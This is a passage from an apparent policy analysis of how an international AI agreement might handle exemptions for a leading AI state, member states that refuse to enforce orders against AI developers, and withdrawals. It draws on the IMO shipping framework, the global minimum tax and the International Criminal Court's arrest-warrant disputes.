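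The exemption is open to any country whose tax system meets the conditions, but only the United States had qualified by 5 January 2026, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). Other governments with large companies have a reason to seek the same terms. A government that has not yet passed the minimum tax may also wonder why its companies should be subject to it when their American competitors are exempt.

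Members did not withdraw en masse when the exemption began. The accounting firm RSM counts 147 members in the January agreement, which also provides for later reviews. According to EY, members that had already enacted the tax committed to implementing the new arrangement. But these were promises made on the day of the deal, and the governments most likely to lose interest are probably those that had not yet enacted the tax.

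More of the reporting requirements remained in place than in aviation. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, points out that US-based groups must still file under the full rules for 2024 and 2025 and have continuing obligations where domestic top-up taxes apply. A country that taxes profits on its own territory needs the figures to calculate the tax, so the company has to supply them whether or not its home state takes part.

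### Shipping: the net-zero framework

In April 2025, member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a net-zero framework by 63 votes to 16. From 2028, the framework would have set two limits on the greenhouse gas emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. A ship that exceeded them would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far it exceeded them. The money would have gone to a fund, partly to help developing countries adopt cleaner ships.

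The framework covered large ocean-going ships under every flag. The United States is a member of the IMO, so this was technically a dispute within the organisation. However, a member can opt out of an amendment to the IMO's pollution treaty by formally objecting, but its ships must still meet the new standard in the ports of states that apply it. Opting out would therefore not have protected American shipping companies abroad, which gave the United States a reason to stop the rule altogether.

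In August 2025 four members of the US cabinet rejected the framework as a global carbon tax, in a *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). In October the administration named the penalties it was considering for countries that voted in favour. According to Supply Chain Dive, these included extra port fees, a ban on those countries' ships in American ports, visa restrictions for crews, penalties in government contracts and sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies.

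European envoys and officials, speaking anonymously, said their colleagues had been threatened with personal consequences, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. Foreign diplomats quoted in The San Juan Daily Star said most such threats targeted leaders of poorer or small countries that depend on the United States. The White House, the State Department and the Energy Department strongly denied making personal threats or intimidating diplomats, but acknowledged derailing the deal.

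The member states met in October to adopt the framework, but on 17 October they voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that China, India and Panama voted for the delay after supporting the framework in April. Japan, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention, as did South Korea, according to the engine industry association CIMAC. A few Pacific island states that had earlier considered the framework too weak to vote for now backed it.

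American pressure probably explains only part of this. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to object, and a State Department official said that American opposition had made it easier for countries with reservations to vote against the deal. Turnout also rose from 103 delegations in April to 127 in October. If all the April delegations returned, the 24 newcomers and the 16 original opponents could have cast at most 40 of the 57 votes, so at least 17 came from states that had voted in favour or abstained in April.

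The motion to adjourn also gave governments a convenient way to change position, because they could support it without rejecting the framework. It needed 54 votes from the 106 delegations that voted. If the same delegations had voted on the framework itself, 36 could have blocked it, since adoption required a two-thirds majority. Seas At Risk, a group of environmental organisations, cautions against reading every vote for delay, or every abstention, as opposition to the framework.

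In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon its Net-Zero Framework. Members left the framework unchanged at the spring session but agreed to consider amendments, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*. Dialogue Earth cites an analyst who thought American pressure was less effective this time and found that most of the countries that spoke still preferred the existing text.

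This majority did not secure adoption. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that at the start of the next session, on 30 November, the IMO gave the regular committee the day it had reserved for a vote. The committee then approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026), the new text replaces the two limits with one that would split into two at an unspecified later date, and leaves the targets open. Companies that missed a target could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return.

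The measures would now start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply by 2030. The original framework formally remains an option, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers its adoption increasingly unlikely. Any substantive change must also circulate for six months before adoption, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026).

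The delay did not stop reporting. Large ships have reported their yearly fuel consumption since 2019 under a separate IMO rule, and the committee had the 2025 figures on its agenda at the same session. Governments had created this reporting duty years before the charge, so opponents could block the charge without affecting the reporting.

### What the concessions saved and cost

| | Aviation | Tax | Shipping |
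|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained relief | All airlines on long-haul routes | Groups based in the United States | All shipping companies |
| What members saved | The scheme within Europe, and aircraft sales to China | The tax on other groups, and protection from section 899 | The talks, and protection from the threatened port fees and sanctions |
| What they gave up | About three-fifths of the planned coverage | Top-up tax on US groups' profits, except where a domestic top-up tax applies | The charge until at least 2029, and probably some of its strength |
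| Reporting afterwards | Lost for long-haul flights, later rebuilt through home states | Continues, mainly where domestic top-up taxes apply | Continues |

No member had to leave in any of the three cases. The concessions also spared members a dispute that might have done more damage than the lost coverage, although nobody can know whether the United States would have carried out all its threats. But the EU's one-year pause has lasted fourteen years, and the IMO's one-year pause has become a delay of at least two years. A home state that wins a temporary concession has little reason to help negotiate a permanent rule, because it keeps the benefit while the talks continue.

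Delay also affects companies that were ready to comply. In October 2026 sustainable methanol cost more than twice as much per unit of energy as conventional ship fuel, so a shipowner that switches early pays more than its competitors and cannot be sure that the rules will ever reward it. After the December session, IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, warned that uncertainty could hold up investment and lead to differing national and regional rules. An AI developer that had already limited its training runs in expectation of a treaty would face a similar problem, and its model could stop being competitive before a one-year delay ended.

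How fairly an exemption treats competitors can depend on how members define it. The aviation exemption applied to routes, so Lufthansa and United both stopped needing allowances for a flight between Frankfurt and Chicago. The tax exemption depends on where the parent company is located. A German group and an American group with identical subsidiaries in a low-tax country can now face different tax bills, which gives the German group a reason to lobby for the same relief.

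Neither the 5,000-kilometre limit nor the tax exemption names the country it was designed to satisfy. General wording makes a concession easier to defend, but it also gives other states conditions they can try to meet. If an AI agreement exempted developers from any state with "adequate" national testing, its members would soon have to decide whether several other states' testing was adequate too.

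### Exempting the leading AI state

Suppose that the main home state of AI developers refuses to join, threatens retaliation and demands an exemption for its companies. The best argument against granting it is that an exemption would weaken an AI agreement more than it weakened the three examples. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever flight emits it, and a million euros of tax is worth the same whoever pays it, so covering 40 per cent of emissions or profits still achieves something. But if the danger comes from the most advanced AI systems, and the exempt state builds most of them, the agreement would mainly restrict developers that pose less danger. Those developers might also lose customers and engineers to the exempt ones. The exempt state's main rival would demand the same treatment, and once both had it, an agreement to halt superintelligence would not cover the developers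 most likely to build it.

The best reply is that an exemption from foreign enforcement need not cover everything. Members could stop trying to punish what a developer does in its home state and still apply their rules to its data centres, products and incidents on their own territory, as countries with domestic top-up taxes do with American companies. They would keep receiving information about some of the world's most advanced models, and they could widen the rules later if an accident changed the home state's position. Partial coverage might also reduce the danger directly. If ten developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, the combined risk would be about 18 per cent. If three of the ten were outside the exempt state and were made safe, the risk would fall to about 13 per cent.

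That calculation favours the exemption by assuming that the ten developers are equally dangerous and that the exempt seven do not speed up when the others slow down. The reply is persuasive for an agreement about early warning or the safe use of AI within its members' borders, but not for one meant to prevent superintelligence, because a single exempt developer could build it.

If members make a concession, how much control they keep will depend on its wording. An exemption for training outside member states would leave the tenant in the data centre example fully covered, because it trains on a member's territory. An exemption for every developer based in the home state would free that tenant from the rules, and the host would lose its power to cut off a customer in its own country. The host might also lose its legal basis for asking how much computing power that customer uses, unless the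 exemption expressly preserved reporting.

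## Members that stay but do not carry out the contested measure

If the members refuse an exemption, the host government can still decline to cut the tenant off. It stays in the agreement, sends its reports and accepts any criticism. The International Criminal Court relies on its members to make arrests, but since 2010 some have stayed in the court while declining to make them. They have been especially unwilling to arrest leaders of states that never joined.

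### Omar al-Bashir of Sudan

Sudan is not a member of the International Criminal Court, and the alleged crimes in Darfur took place on Sudanese soil, so the court had no territorial jurisdiction. It could act only because the UN Security Council referred Darfur to it in March 2005. The referral, Resolution 1593, required Sudan to cooperate with the court and urged all other states to do so. The court issued warrants for President Bashir in 2009 and 2010. An AI agreement could not rely on a Security Council referral in a dispute with the United States or China, since either could veto it.

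Bashir travelled widely despite the warrants. Quartz's *Sudan’s president has made 74 trips across the world* covers the first seven years, using travel data from the news organisation Nuba Reports. Human rights lawyers who mapped his journeys over a longer period counted about 150, including 74 from 2015 to 2017.

These totals overstate how often members refused to arrest him. By 2016 he had visited at least 22 states, at least seven of them members. The others had no treaty duty to arrest him. He also chose his destinations, and the lawyers counted 23 trips that he planned and then cancelled. Sudan Tribune's *List of states Sudanese president avoided since ICC warrant* reports that he stayed away from a 2009 summit in Venezuela, a member, even though President Hugo Chávez had vowed to protect him. The growth in his travel suggests that he and his hosts learned from earlier visits to expect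 few consequences.

The African Union (AU) also made refusal easier. It had asked the Security Council to postpone the case, fearing it would harm the Darfur peace process, but the council did not act. In July 2009 the AU decided that its members should not help to arrest Bashir, and it repeated this in 2010. About thirty African governments now had a treaty duty to the court and a contrary instruction from the AU. The AU could not release them from the Rome Statute, but it gave them a political justification for refusing. Botswana publicly rejected the AU's position and said it would honour its duty to the court.

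The court's judges can report a refusal to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' annual meeting, and also to the Security Council if the Council referred the case. They issued findings of non-compliance over Bashir's visits against Malawi and Chad in 2011, the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2014, Djibouti and Uganda in 2016, and South Africa and Jordan in 2017.

South Africa came closest to arresting Sudan's Omar al-Bashir. When he attended an African Union summit in Johannesburg in June 2015, a local human rights group went to court, and a judge ordered the government to keep him in the country. He left before the summit ended, in breach of the order (Africanews, *ICC reports Jordan to UN Security Council over Sudan's Bashir visit*, 2017). South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal later held that the government had broken both South African law and the Rome Statute.

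Local groups had some success elsewhere too. In 2013 Bashir left Nigeria less than 24 hours after he arrived, without giving a scheduled speech, while a Nigerian coalition was asking the courts to order his arrest. In 2014 he also left a conference in the Democratic Republic of Congo early. Humanity United's *A missing piece on Africa and the ICC* reports that some Congolese government sources credited activists with his departure, but others denied this.

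### Vladimir Putin and later cases

The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Putin in March 2023 over the alleged unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia would have vetoed a Security Council referral, so the court relied on Ukraine's acceptance of its jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory. This is closer to the AI case than a council referral would be, because the members are acting against a non-member's national without the council's help.

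South Africa faced the same problem again that August, when it hosted a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies. It consulted the court in advance, and the court confirmed the duty to arrest Putin. The government then applied for a domestic arrest warrant. TRT World's *Why Mongolia is unlikely to face any action despite not arresting Putin* reports that it also asked him not to come and that he took part by video link, which let South Africa avoid both a breach and an arrest.

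Mongolia received Putin in September 2024, the first member of the International Criminal Court to do so after the court issued a warrant for his arrest. It had known of the court's request since 2 May 2023 but asked for a consultation only on 30 August 2024, three days before he arrived. It argued that a serving head of state has immunity under customary international law. The judges replied that consultations must be timely to be meaningful, and on 24 October they found that Mongolia had failed in its duty. Weatherall (2025), in *Finding Under art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute*, notes that the judges referred the case to the Assembly mainly because Mongolia had given no sign that it would cooperate next time.

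The next case was Tajikistan, which told the court on 25 September 2025 that it could not arrest Putin but denied that this was a refusal to cooperate, as Azatlyk Radiosy's *HJK Täjigistandan Putini tussag etmändigi üçin düşündiriş bermegini soraýar* reports. Tajikistan cited immunity and a 2008 agreement among former Soviet states that promised their leaders safe and unhindered movement. Putin visited two weeks after Tajikistan told the court this.

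The judges rejected this defence in March 2026, and ZMINA's *International Criminal Court declares Tajikistan’s failure to execute arrest warrant for Putin* (2026) sets out their reasoning. A member cannot escape its duties by promising other states to protect their officials, and Tajikistan had ratified the Rome Statute eight years before it signed the agreement. The agreement also appears to preserve its parties' obligations under other treaties.

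Italy refused to surrender a suspect who was not a head of state. In January 2025 its police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan whom the International Criminal Court wanted for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Two days later the government flew him home. It cited legal errors and the danger he posed, while critics pointed to Italy's reliance on Libya to stop migrant boats. The judges found against Italy in October 2025 and later voted two to one to refer the case to the December 2026 session of the Assembly of States Parties, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

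### What refusal cost, and whether it spread

The direct penalties were slight. Judges did not refer South Africa to the Assembly or the Security Council, and the International Bar Association's *Putin's visit to Mongolia defies ICC arrest warrant* says that South Africa faced no repercussions. Judges referred Jordan to the Security Council, but in 2019 the appeals judges upheld the finding against Jordan and cancelled the referral, partly because South Africa, which had also sought consultations, had been treated more leniently.

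Mongolia drew wide public criticism, and other members privately told it they were disappointed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tajikistan* (2025). The Assembly took note of the finding and put non-cooperation on the agenda of its future sessions. Its first debate on the subject, in December 2025, made little progress, according to Justice Info's *After the ICC Assembly, the elephants remain in the room*. Under the Rome Statute, a member can lose its vote in the Assembly for falling two years behind with its contributions, but there is no such penalty for letting a suspect go.

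The Assembly's other tools are also mild. Its officers write to a government before a visit, ask other members to raise the matter, and invite the government to explain afterwards. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) records that the Assembly's president wrote to Tajikistan's foreign minister on 7 October 2025, the day before Putin arrived, and published the letter only after the visit had begun.

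With so little to fear, one might expect members that refused once to stop cooperating altogether. Several did not:

| Member | Suspect it let go or promised not to arrest | What it did in another case |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Bashir, 2011 | A new president refused to receive him in 2012 |
| Chad | Bashir, several visits | Surrendered Maxime Mokom, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, in 2022 |
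| South Africa | Bashir, 2015 | Applied for a domestic warrant for Putin in 2023 |
| Poland | Benjamin Netanyahu, if he attended a ceremony in 2025 | The prime minister said Poland would arrest Putin |
| Germany | Netanyahu, whom the chancellor promised a safe visit | Arrested and surrendered Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan suspect, in 2025 |

The statements about Netanyahu and Putin come from *Ending Immunity, Ending Impunity*, by two human rights organisations, and Parliamentarians for Global Action records El Hishri's surrender. Statements should count for less than arrests here, since Poland has not had to arrest either leader. But Chad's surrender of Mokom is strong evidence that a government can refuse one arrest and still make another, although Mokom had no state backing him that could punish Chad.

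Refusal can still be a step towards leaving. The International Criminal Court has issued findings against at least eleven members for failing to make an arrest, and four of them gave notice of withdrawal at some point. South Africa and Hungary later reversed course, while Chad and Tajikistan are now leaving. Tajikistan's notice is dated 20 November 2026, when Putin was again in its capital, and takes effect a year later, according to The Insider's *Tajikistan moves to withdraw from International Criminal Court after Putin’s visit* (2026). A human rights advocate quoted there suspects that the Tajik government also wants to protect its own officials from prosecution. The finding may therefore have contributed to Tajikistan's exit without being the main cause.

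Refusal to arrest also spread from one suspect to the next. Governments that received Putin could see that Bashir's hosts had faced almost no consequences. This effect is hard to measure because governments that never invite a suspect leave no record of why.

### The reasons governments give

Immunity is the most common legal reason members give for not complying, and it has some force. The judges have consistently rejected it, but on different grounds. In 2011 they told Malawi that customary law recognises no immunity for heads of state before international courts. In the Congolese case of 2014 they said instead that the Security Council had implicitly removed Bashir's immunity. They had no Security Council resolution to rely on in Mongolia's case, so they held that a member's duty to the court takes priority over its duties to another state.

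Weatherall, a lawyer at the US State Department, argues that the Rome Statute deals with immunity before the court itself but does not settle whether national police may arrest a foreign president. European governments have also been inconsistent about immunity. The statute of the Council of Europe's tribunal for aggression against Ukraine gives serving leaders immunity in practice, as The Moscow Times' *Did the International Criminal Court Just Ease Restrictions on Putin?* (2026) points out.

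Many governments treat leaders from some non-member states differently from others, which they would not do if a sincere view of the law explained their refusals to arrest. FIDH and REDRESS's *Ending Immunity, Ending Impunity* (2025) contrasts France's commitment to arrest Putin with its claim that Netanyahu has immunity. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member of the International Criminal Court, so the legal question is the same. The report also found that 39 of the 59 members that responded publicly to the warrant for Netanyahu were supportive, which is less than a third of all 125 members.

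Mongolia's explanations suggest that its dependence on Russia mattered more than its legal argument. It told the judges that Putin had immunity, but answered public criticism by citing its reliance on Russian energy, according to Novyny.LIVE's *ICC rules on Mongolia's refusal to arrest Putin*. Dependence can also lead a member to cooperate with the court. In 2012, when Malawi needed Western aid, President Joyce Banda refused to receive Bashir, citing the economic consequences of a visit. The AU moved its summit from Malawi to Ethiopia.

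Peace negotiations can be a serious reason not to arrest a visiting leader. Laurent Goetschel, who directs the Swiss foundation Swisspeace, says that leaders who fear arrest are reluctant to attend talks. Yet Bashir and Putin travelled to member states mostly for regional summits, anniversaries and ordinary diplomacy. The need for peace talks does not explain why the hosts had to receive them on those visits.

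African governments also complained of unequal treatment. Until January 2016 the court had opened full investigations only in Africa, though African governments had themselves referred several of those situations to it. Since then the court has sought the arrest of Russian and Israeli leaders, and members in Europe and Asia have refused to act. The complaint about Africa may have helped unite AU members, but it cannot explain these later refusals, which are more closely associated with a member's ties to the suspect's government than with its region.

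Research on backlash, meaning organised attempts to weaken an international court, points in the same direction. Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer (2016) compared attempts to restrict three African regional courts. Each began after a ruling that embarrassed a government:

- The Gambia tried to limit the West African court's power over human rights after rulings on the torture of journalists. Other members rejected the plan.
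- Kenya tried to abolish the East African court after a ruling on an election to the regional legislature. It failed, but members restructured the court.
- Zimbabwe attacked the Southern African tribunal after it ruled for white farmers whose land the state had seized. Members suspended the tribunal and took away private parties' right to bring cases.

Alter and her colleagues attribute the different results to how well regional officials, parliaments and civil society groups organised to defend each court. This matters for selective refusal because a government that ignores one order can go on to lead a campaign to remove the power to issue such orders. Erik Voeten (2020) links many such campaigns to populist leaders, who present foreign judges as a constraint on the people's will, often after rulings that hurt their supporters.

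Courtney Hillebrecht and Scott Straus (2017) argue that governments cooperate with the International Criminal Court when a case weakens their domestic rivals, and hold back when it threatens them. This fits Uganda, which asked the court to investigate a rebel group and helped with the trial of one of its commanders, but received Bashir twice without arresting him. It fits less well with Kelley's study of the American non-surrender agreements, which found that many governments kept their commitment to the court even though doing so hurt them in some way. Self-interest seems to explain which orders a member refuses, but many members refuse none, which their commitment to the court helps to explain.

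### Deferral, consultation, evidence and votes

The Rome Statute allows the Security Council to defer an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. In 2002 and 2003 the council did this for peacekeepers from non-member states, after the United States threatened to block peacekeeping missions. It did not renew the deferral in 2004. In 2013 African governments asked the council to defer the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. Seven of the fifteen council members voted in favour, two short of the nine required, and the other eight abstained. To the African Union, deferral seemed to be available to the United States but not to African states.

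A deferral that lapses each year unless members vote to renew it is still safer than an open-ended pause, because its supporters have to persuade members again each time. But the body that grants deferrals should not give the developer's home state a veto. Otherwise the home state could block any deferral for a member that hosts a rival's developer while demanding one for a member that hosts its own.

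The other formal option is consultation. Article 97 of the Rome Statute requires a member to consult the court without delay if it has a problem carrying out a request. On 9 June 2026 the court's judges explained the procedure in detail for the first time, after a member asked whether it could host peace talks that Putin might attend. The court withheld the member's name, but Swissinfo's *ICC ruling limits Switzerland over Putin arrest warrant* cites reporting by the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the member was Switzerland.

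Maia (2026) explains in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?* that a member seeking consultation must have a concrete difficulty with a specific request, and that its duty to make the arrest continues during the consultation. Only a Security Council deferral can suspend that duty. If the United Nations formally convened a peace conference on a member's territory, however, the judges could consider the member's duties under the UN Charter when deciding whether it had broken the rules, but this would not apply to talks under any other sponsor.

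In 2023, South Africa consulted early and complied. Mongolia, which asked only days before the visit, and Italy, which did not ask at all, did not comply. This is weak evidence that consultation changes minds, because the governments most willing to comply may also be the ones that ask early. But once a government has received a clear answer, it can no longer claim that it misunderstood its duty.

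Evidence standards affect how much a member has to take on trust. The court's judges issue a warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime. They need substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Members therefore have to make the arrest at the lowest standard, and their national authorities may not re-examine whether the warrant was justified. This is tolerable for an arrest, because a trial follows and the suspect can be released. But an AI developer that loses a half-finished training run may not be able to recover the time.

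Higher voting thresholds might produce orders that more members are willing to carry out. Suppose an agreement has 20 members, each equally likely to be the host. If an order passes with 11 votes, the chance that the host voted for it is 55 per cent. With 15 votes, the chance is 75 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, because the host has more to lose than other members and is more likely to vote against. A 15-vote threshold also lets six opponents block an order, whereas blocking one under a simple majority takes ten.

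### A host that will not cut off its tenant

In the data centre example, a host that depends on the tenant's home state for chips, trade or defence would probably behave as Mongolia did. It would stay in the agreement, say it supports the agreement's aims, and find a legal reason not to act. An investment treaty or a promise to respect foreign companies' cloud contracts could serve the same purpose as Tajikistan's 2008 agreement. An AI agreement could make governments disclose such promises when they join and state which obligation takes priority.

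The host might also do as South Africa did and quietly ask the tenant to leave before the council issues an order. The host would then stay within the rules, but the tenant could move its training run to its home country, where inspectors could not see it.

One member's refusal to carry out an order would damage an AI agreement much more than it damages the International Criminal Court, because a developer needs only one willing host with enough chips, while a suspect still risks arrest in other members. If ten members have enough chips and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 65 per cent. The developer would also look for the host most likely to refuse, much as Omar al-Bashir chose his destinations with care.

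Enforcement against a training run also has less time to work than an arrest warrant does. The International Criminal Court's warrants stayed in force for years, and Bashir or Putin lost something each time he cancelled a trip. The judges took about seven weeks after Putin's visit to rule against Mongolia, five months to rule against Tajikistan and two years to rule against South Africa. A training run could finish within any of those periods, so a host that only asks for more time may in practice have refused.

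Drafters could reduce this problem by separating a temporary limit from a final order. The agreement's body might be able to require a pause of two or three weeks on modest evidence, giving the host time to consult the body and the tenant time to respond. A permanent cut-off would need stronger evidence and a larger vote. The tenant would want a quick decision because its training would be paused, whereas it would benefit from delay if training could continue during consultation. The pause would have to end automatically if the body failed to decide, or hosts would come to see it as a permanent cut-off.

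Domestic law could matter more than any finding by the agreement's body. South Africa's government faced its most immediate pressure from a judge in Pretoria, who could act because parliament had made the Rome Statute part of national law. A host could similarly pass a statute that requires its AI regulator to enforce the agreement's orders and lets others sue if the regulator does not. Bashir escaped the court's order by leaving the country. The tenant could not escape one as easily because the chips would stay behind, though it could try to copy the partly trained model abroad first.

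The choice of targets would also affect how many members refuse. Pearce lists regional bias among the political dangers that the International Criminal Court's history suggests for an AI treaty. If the first several orders all went to hosts in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, while similar data centres in Europe kept serving the same developers, those hosts would have a reason to refuse together. A regional organisation could then back their refusal, as the AU backed the states that hosted Bashir without arresting him.

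## Withdrawal from the agreement

A member government that refuses to cut off a developer it hosts may eventually leave the agreement. Most treaties allow a member to withdraw by giving written notice. The member stays bound for a fixed period, often a year, and then keeps only the obligations it has already incurred. Withdrawal usually hurts the other members more than a refusal does, because a state that leaves can stop reporting as well as enforcing.

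### How often states leave

Governments leave treaties every year, but they leave very few of those they join. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 formal exits from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, which is about 25 a year and fewer than one for every three agreements.

States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914, or about four a year. It describes them as typically strategic and costly, often temporary, and often a way to make the organisation change. The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and has given notice that it will leave at the end of December 2026.

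In an earlier statistical study of about 200 withdrawals since 1945, the same two researchers found mainly geopolitical causes. A state is more likely to leave if its foreign policy has moved away from that of the other members, or if other states have left before it. They did not find that nationalism was the main cause, although later research gives it a larger role. Both geopolitical causes could affect an AI agreement. A dispute over an American developer would divide members that are close to the United States from those that are not, and the first exit would make others more likely.

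One exit rarely destroys an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that there is any general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death, and *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* suggests that an exit can strengthen the organisation. The risk of collapse rises if a larger share of the members leave around the same time, and it may rise if a key state leaves. In an AI agreement, the key states would be those with the chip suppliers and the largest data centres. If the Netherlands left, the agreement would lose control over ASML's lithography machines, whereas ten members without chip suppliers or data centres could leave with little effect on enforcement.

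### Withdrawals from the International Criminal Court

Twelve members of the International Criminal Court have announced plans to leave. Two have left, three changed their minds, and seven are in the one-year notice period that the Rome Statute requires. The table lists the most likely reasons, and several governments had more than one.

| Apparent main reason | Member | Announced | Position in December 2026 |
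|---|---|---|---|
| Cases against its own officials | Burundi | October 2016 | Left in October 2017 |
| | Philippines | March 2018 | Left in March 2019 |
| | Venezuela | August 2026 | Leaving in 2027 |
| A warrant for a non-member's leader | South Africa | October 2016 | Cancelled in March 2017 |
| | Hungary | April 2025 | Cancelled in May 2026 |
| | Tajikistan | November 2026 | Leaving in November 2027 |
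| American pressure | Chad | July 2026 | Leaving in July 2027 |
| | Naoero (formerly Nauru) | September 2026 | Leaving in 2027 |
| Alleged bias or neocolonialism | The Gambia | October 2016 | Cancelled in February 2017 |
| | Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | September 2025 | Leaving in June 2027 |

The ICC's 125 members still include the seven that are leaving (Reuters, *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*, 2026). If all seven leave and no state joins, the court will have 118 members by the end of November 2027.

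#### Cases against a member's own officials

The two countries that have left the International Criminal Court did so after its prosecutor began examining their governments' conduct. In April 2016 the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of killings and torture in Burundi, and the government gave notice of withdrawal six months later. In February 2018 the prosecutor began to examine President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs in the Philippines, and Duterte announced the country's withdrawal the following month.

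The International Criminal Court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member, so leaving did not protect the governments of Burundi or the Philippines. Judges authorised a full investigation in Burundi two days before its exit took effect. Duterte is in detention in The Hague, and his trial opened on 30 November 2026, more than seven years after the Philippines left.

These two cases resemble a dispute over a member's own AI developer more than one over a foreign tenant. They suggest that governments will leave despite the consequences when they feel personally threatened, and a government hosting a foreign tenant usually would not feel that way.

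#### Warrants for a non-member's leader

Hungary is the clearest case of a member that tried to leave the International Criminal Court over a warrant for a non-member's leader. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal on 3 April 2025 while he was hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom Hungary had a duty to arrest. Parliament approved the exit on 20 May, and the government gave formal notice on 2 June. Hungary was due to leave one year later, on 2 June 2026.

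Leaving the International Criminal Court was a way for Hungary to side with Israel in public. Orbán called it a "political court", according to Newsday. Netanyahu could already visit Budapest safely, since the Hungarian government had decided not to arrest him. The withdrawal might not have made later visits lawful, because the court had issued the warrant while Hungary was still a member.

Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and his successor, Péter Magyar, had less than two months to stop Hungary's exit from the International Criminal Court. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged him to do so, noting that Hungary would become the only EU member outside the court and that the EU now requires candidate countries to belong to it. Parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay, and the government cancelled the withdrawal on 29 May, four days before it would have taken effect (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2026).

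South Africa tried to leave the International Criminal Court after a dispute over its failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. It gave notice in October 2016, sixteen months after he had flown home from a summit in Johannesburg, and argued that its duty to arrest visiting leaders conflicted with their immunity and with its own work as a peacemaker. In February 2017 a court in Pretoria ruled that the government could not withdraw without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice two weeks later.

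Tajikistan gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court after twice failing to arrest Vladimir Putin. According to Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026), neither the UN's notice nor later official statements establish that the dispute over Putin caused the withdrawal.

Leaving the Rome Statute may not release Tajikistan from its duty to arrest Putin. Article 127(2) requires a state that leaves to keep cooperating in investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect (Trend, *Tajikistan notifies UN of ICC withdrawal, effective November 20, 2027*, 2026), and the warrant for Putin dates from 2023. But a government that ignored this duty as a member is unlikely to honour it afterwards.

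So far, no member has completed a withdrawal over the court's action against a non-member's national. South Africa and Hungary reversed their decisions to leave for domestic reasons, without any concession from the court. South Africa had mainly wanted to avoid a legal and diplomatic embarrassment, and Orbán to support an ally, rather than to escape retaliation. In the data centre example, the host might similarly leave because it sides with the tenant's home state, and compensating it for its losses would then do little to keep it in the agreement.

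#### The American campaign of 2026

On 13 July 2026, the United States began directly asking members of the International Criminal Court to leave. *Rubio vows to ‘dismantle’ International Criminal Court* (Hansler, 2026) reports that senior officials telephoned governments to persuade them to withdraw and stop funding the court. A State Department official warned that countries that rely on American aid and refuse to reject the court's authority were "likely to come under increased scrutiny". Countries that host American forces or benefit from American protection faced similar demands.

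Chad's exit is the most clearly linked to this campaign. On 23 July an American official called Chad's foreign minister, who said the official asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its exit four days later, according to AP's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*.

Chad gives other reasons in its formal notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chad* (2026). It complains that nine of the court's thirteen investigations and the cases of six of its seven detainees concern African countries, and it argues that African courts can now try such crimes themselves. Chad could have made these complaints for years, so the American call probably explains at least the timing.

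The evidence for the other exits is weaker. Naoero's president announced its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (ICC) at the UN in September, citing the court's "increasing irrelevance". President Trump called on all members to leave the same week, and Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* reported that no other country followed that week.

Venezuela had its own reason to leave, because the court was investigating crackdowns on protesters there. Its parliament had taken steps to repeal the Rome Statute in December 2025, seven months before the campaign, according to JusticeInfo's *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw*. But American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and the ruling party was in US-backed talks with the opposition when Venezuela announced its exit, so it is hard to separate US influence from Venezuela's own motive.

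About two weeks into the US campaign against the International Criminal Court, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that five countries had quit, Mangalorean's *Rubio steps up campaign against ICC* reports. That count must include Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments had announced their exits in September 2025. They called the court an instrument of "neocolonial repression" and said they were leaving immediately, but they did not give formal notice until June 2026, so they remain members until June 2027. The three have moved closer to Russia, whose president the court wants to arrest, and a law professor quoted by AP says their rulers also want to avoid prosecution. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) also says that not all seven of the latest withdrawals can be linked to American pressure.

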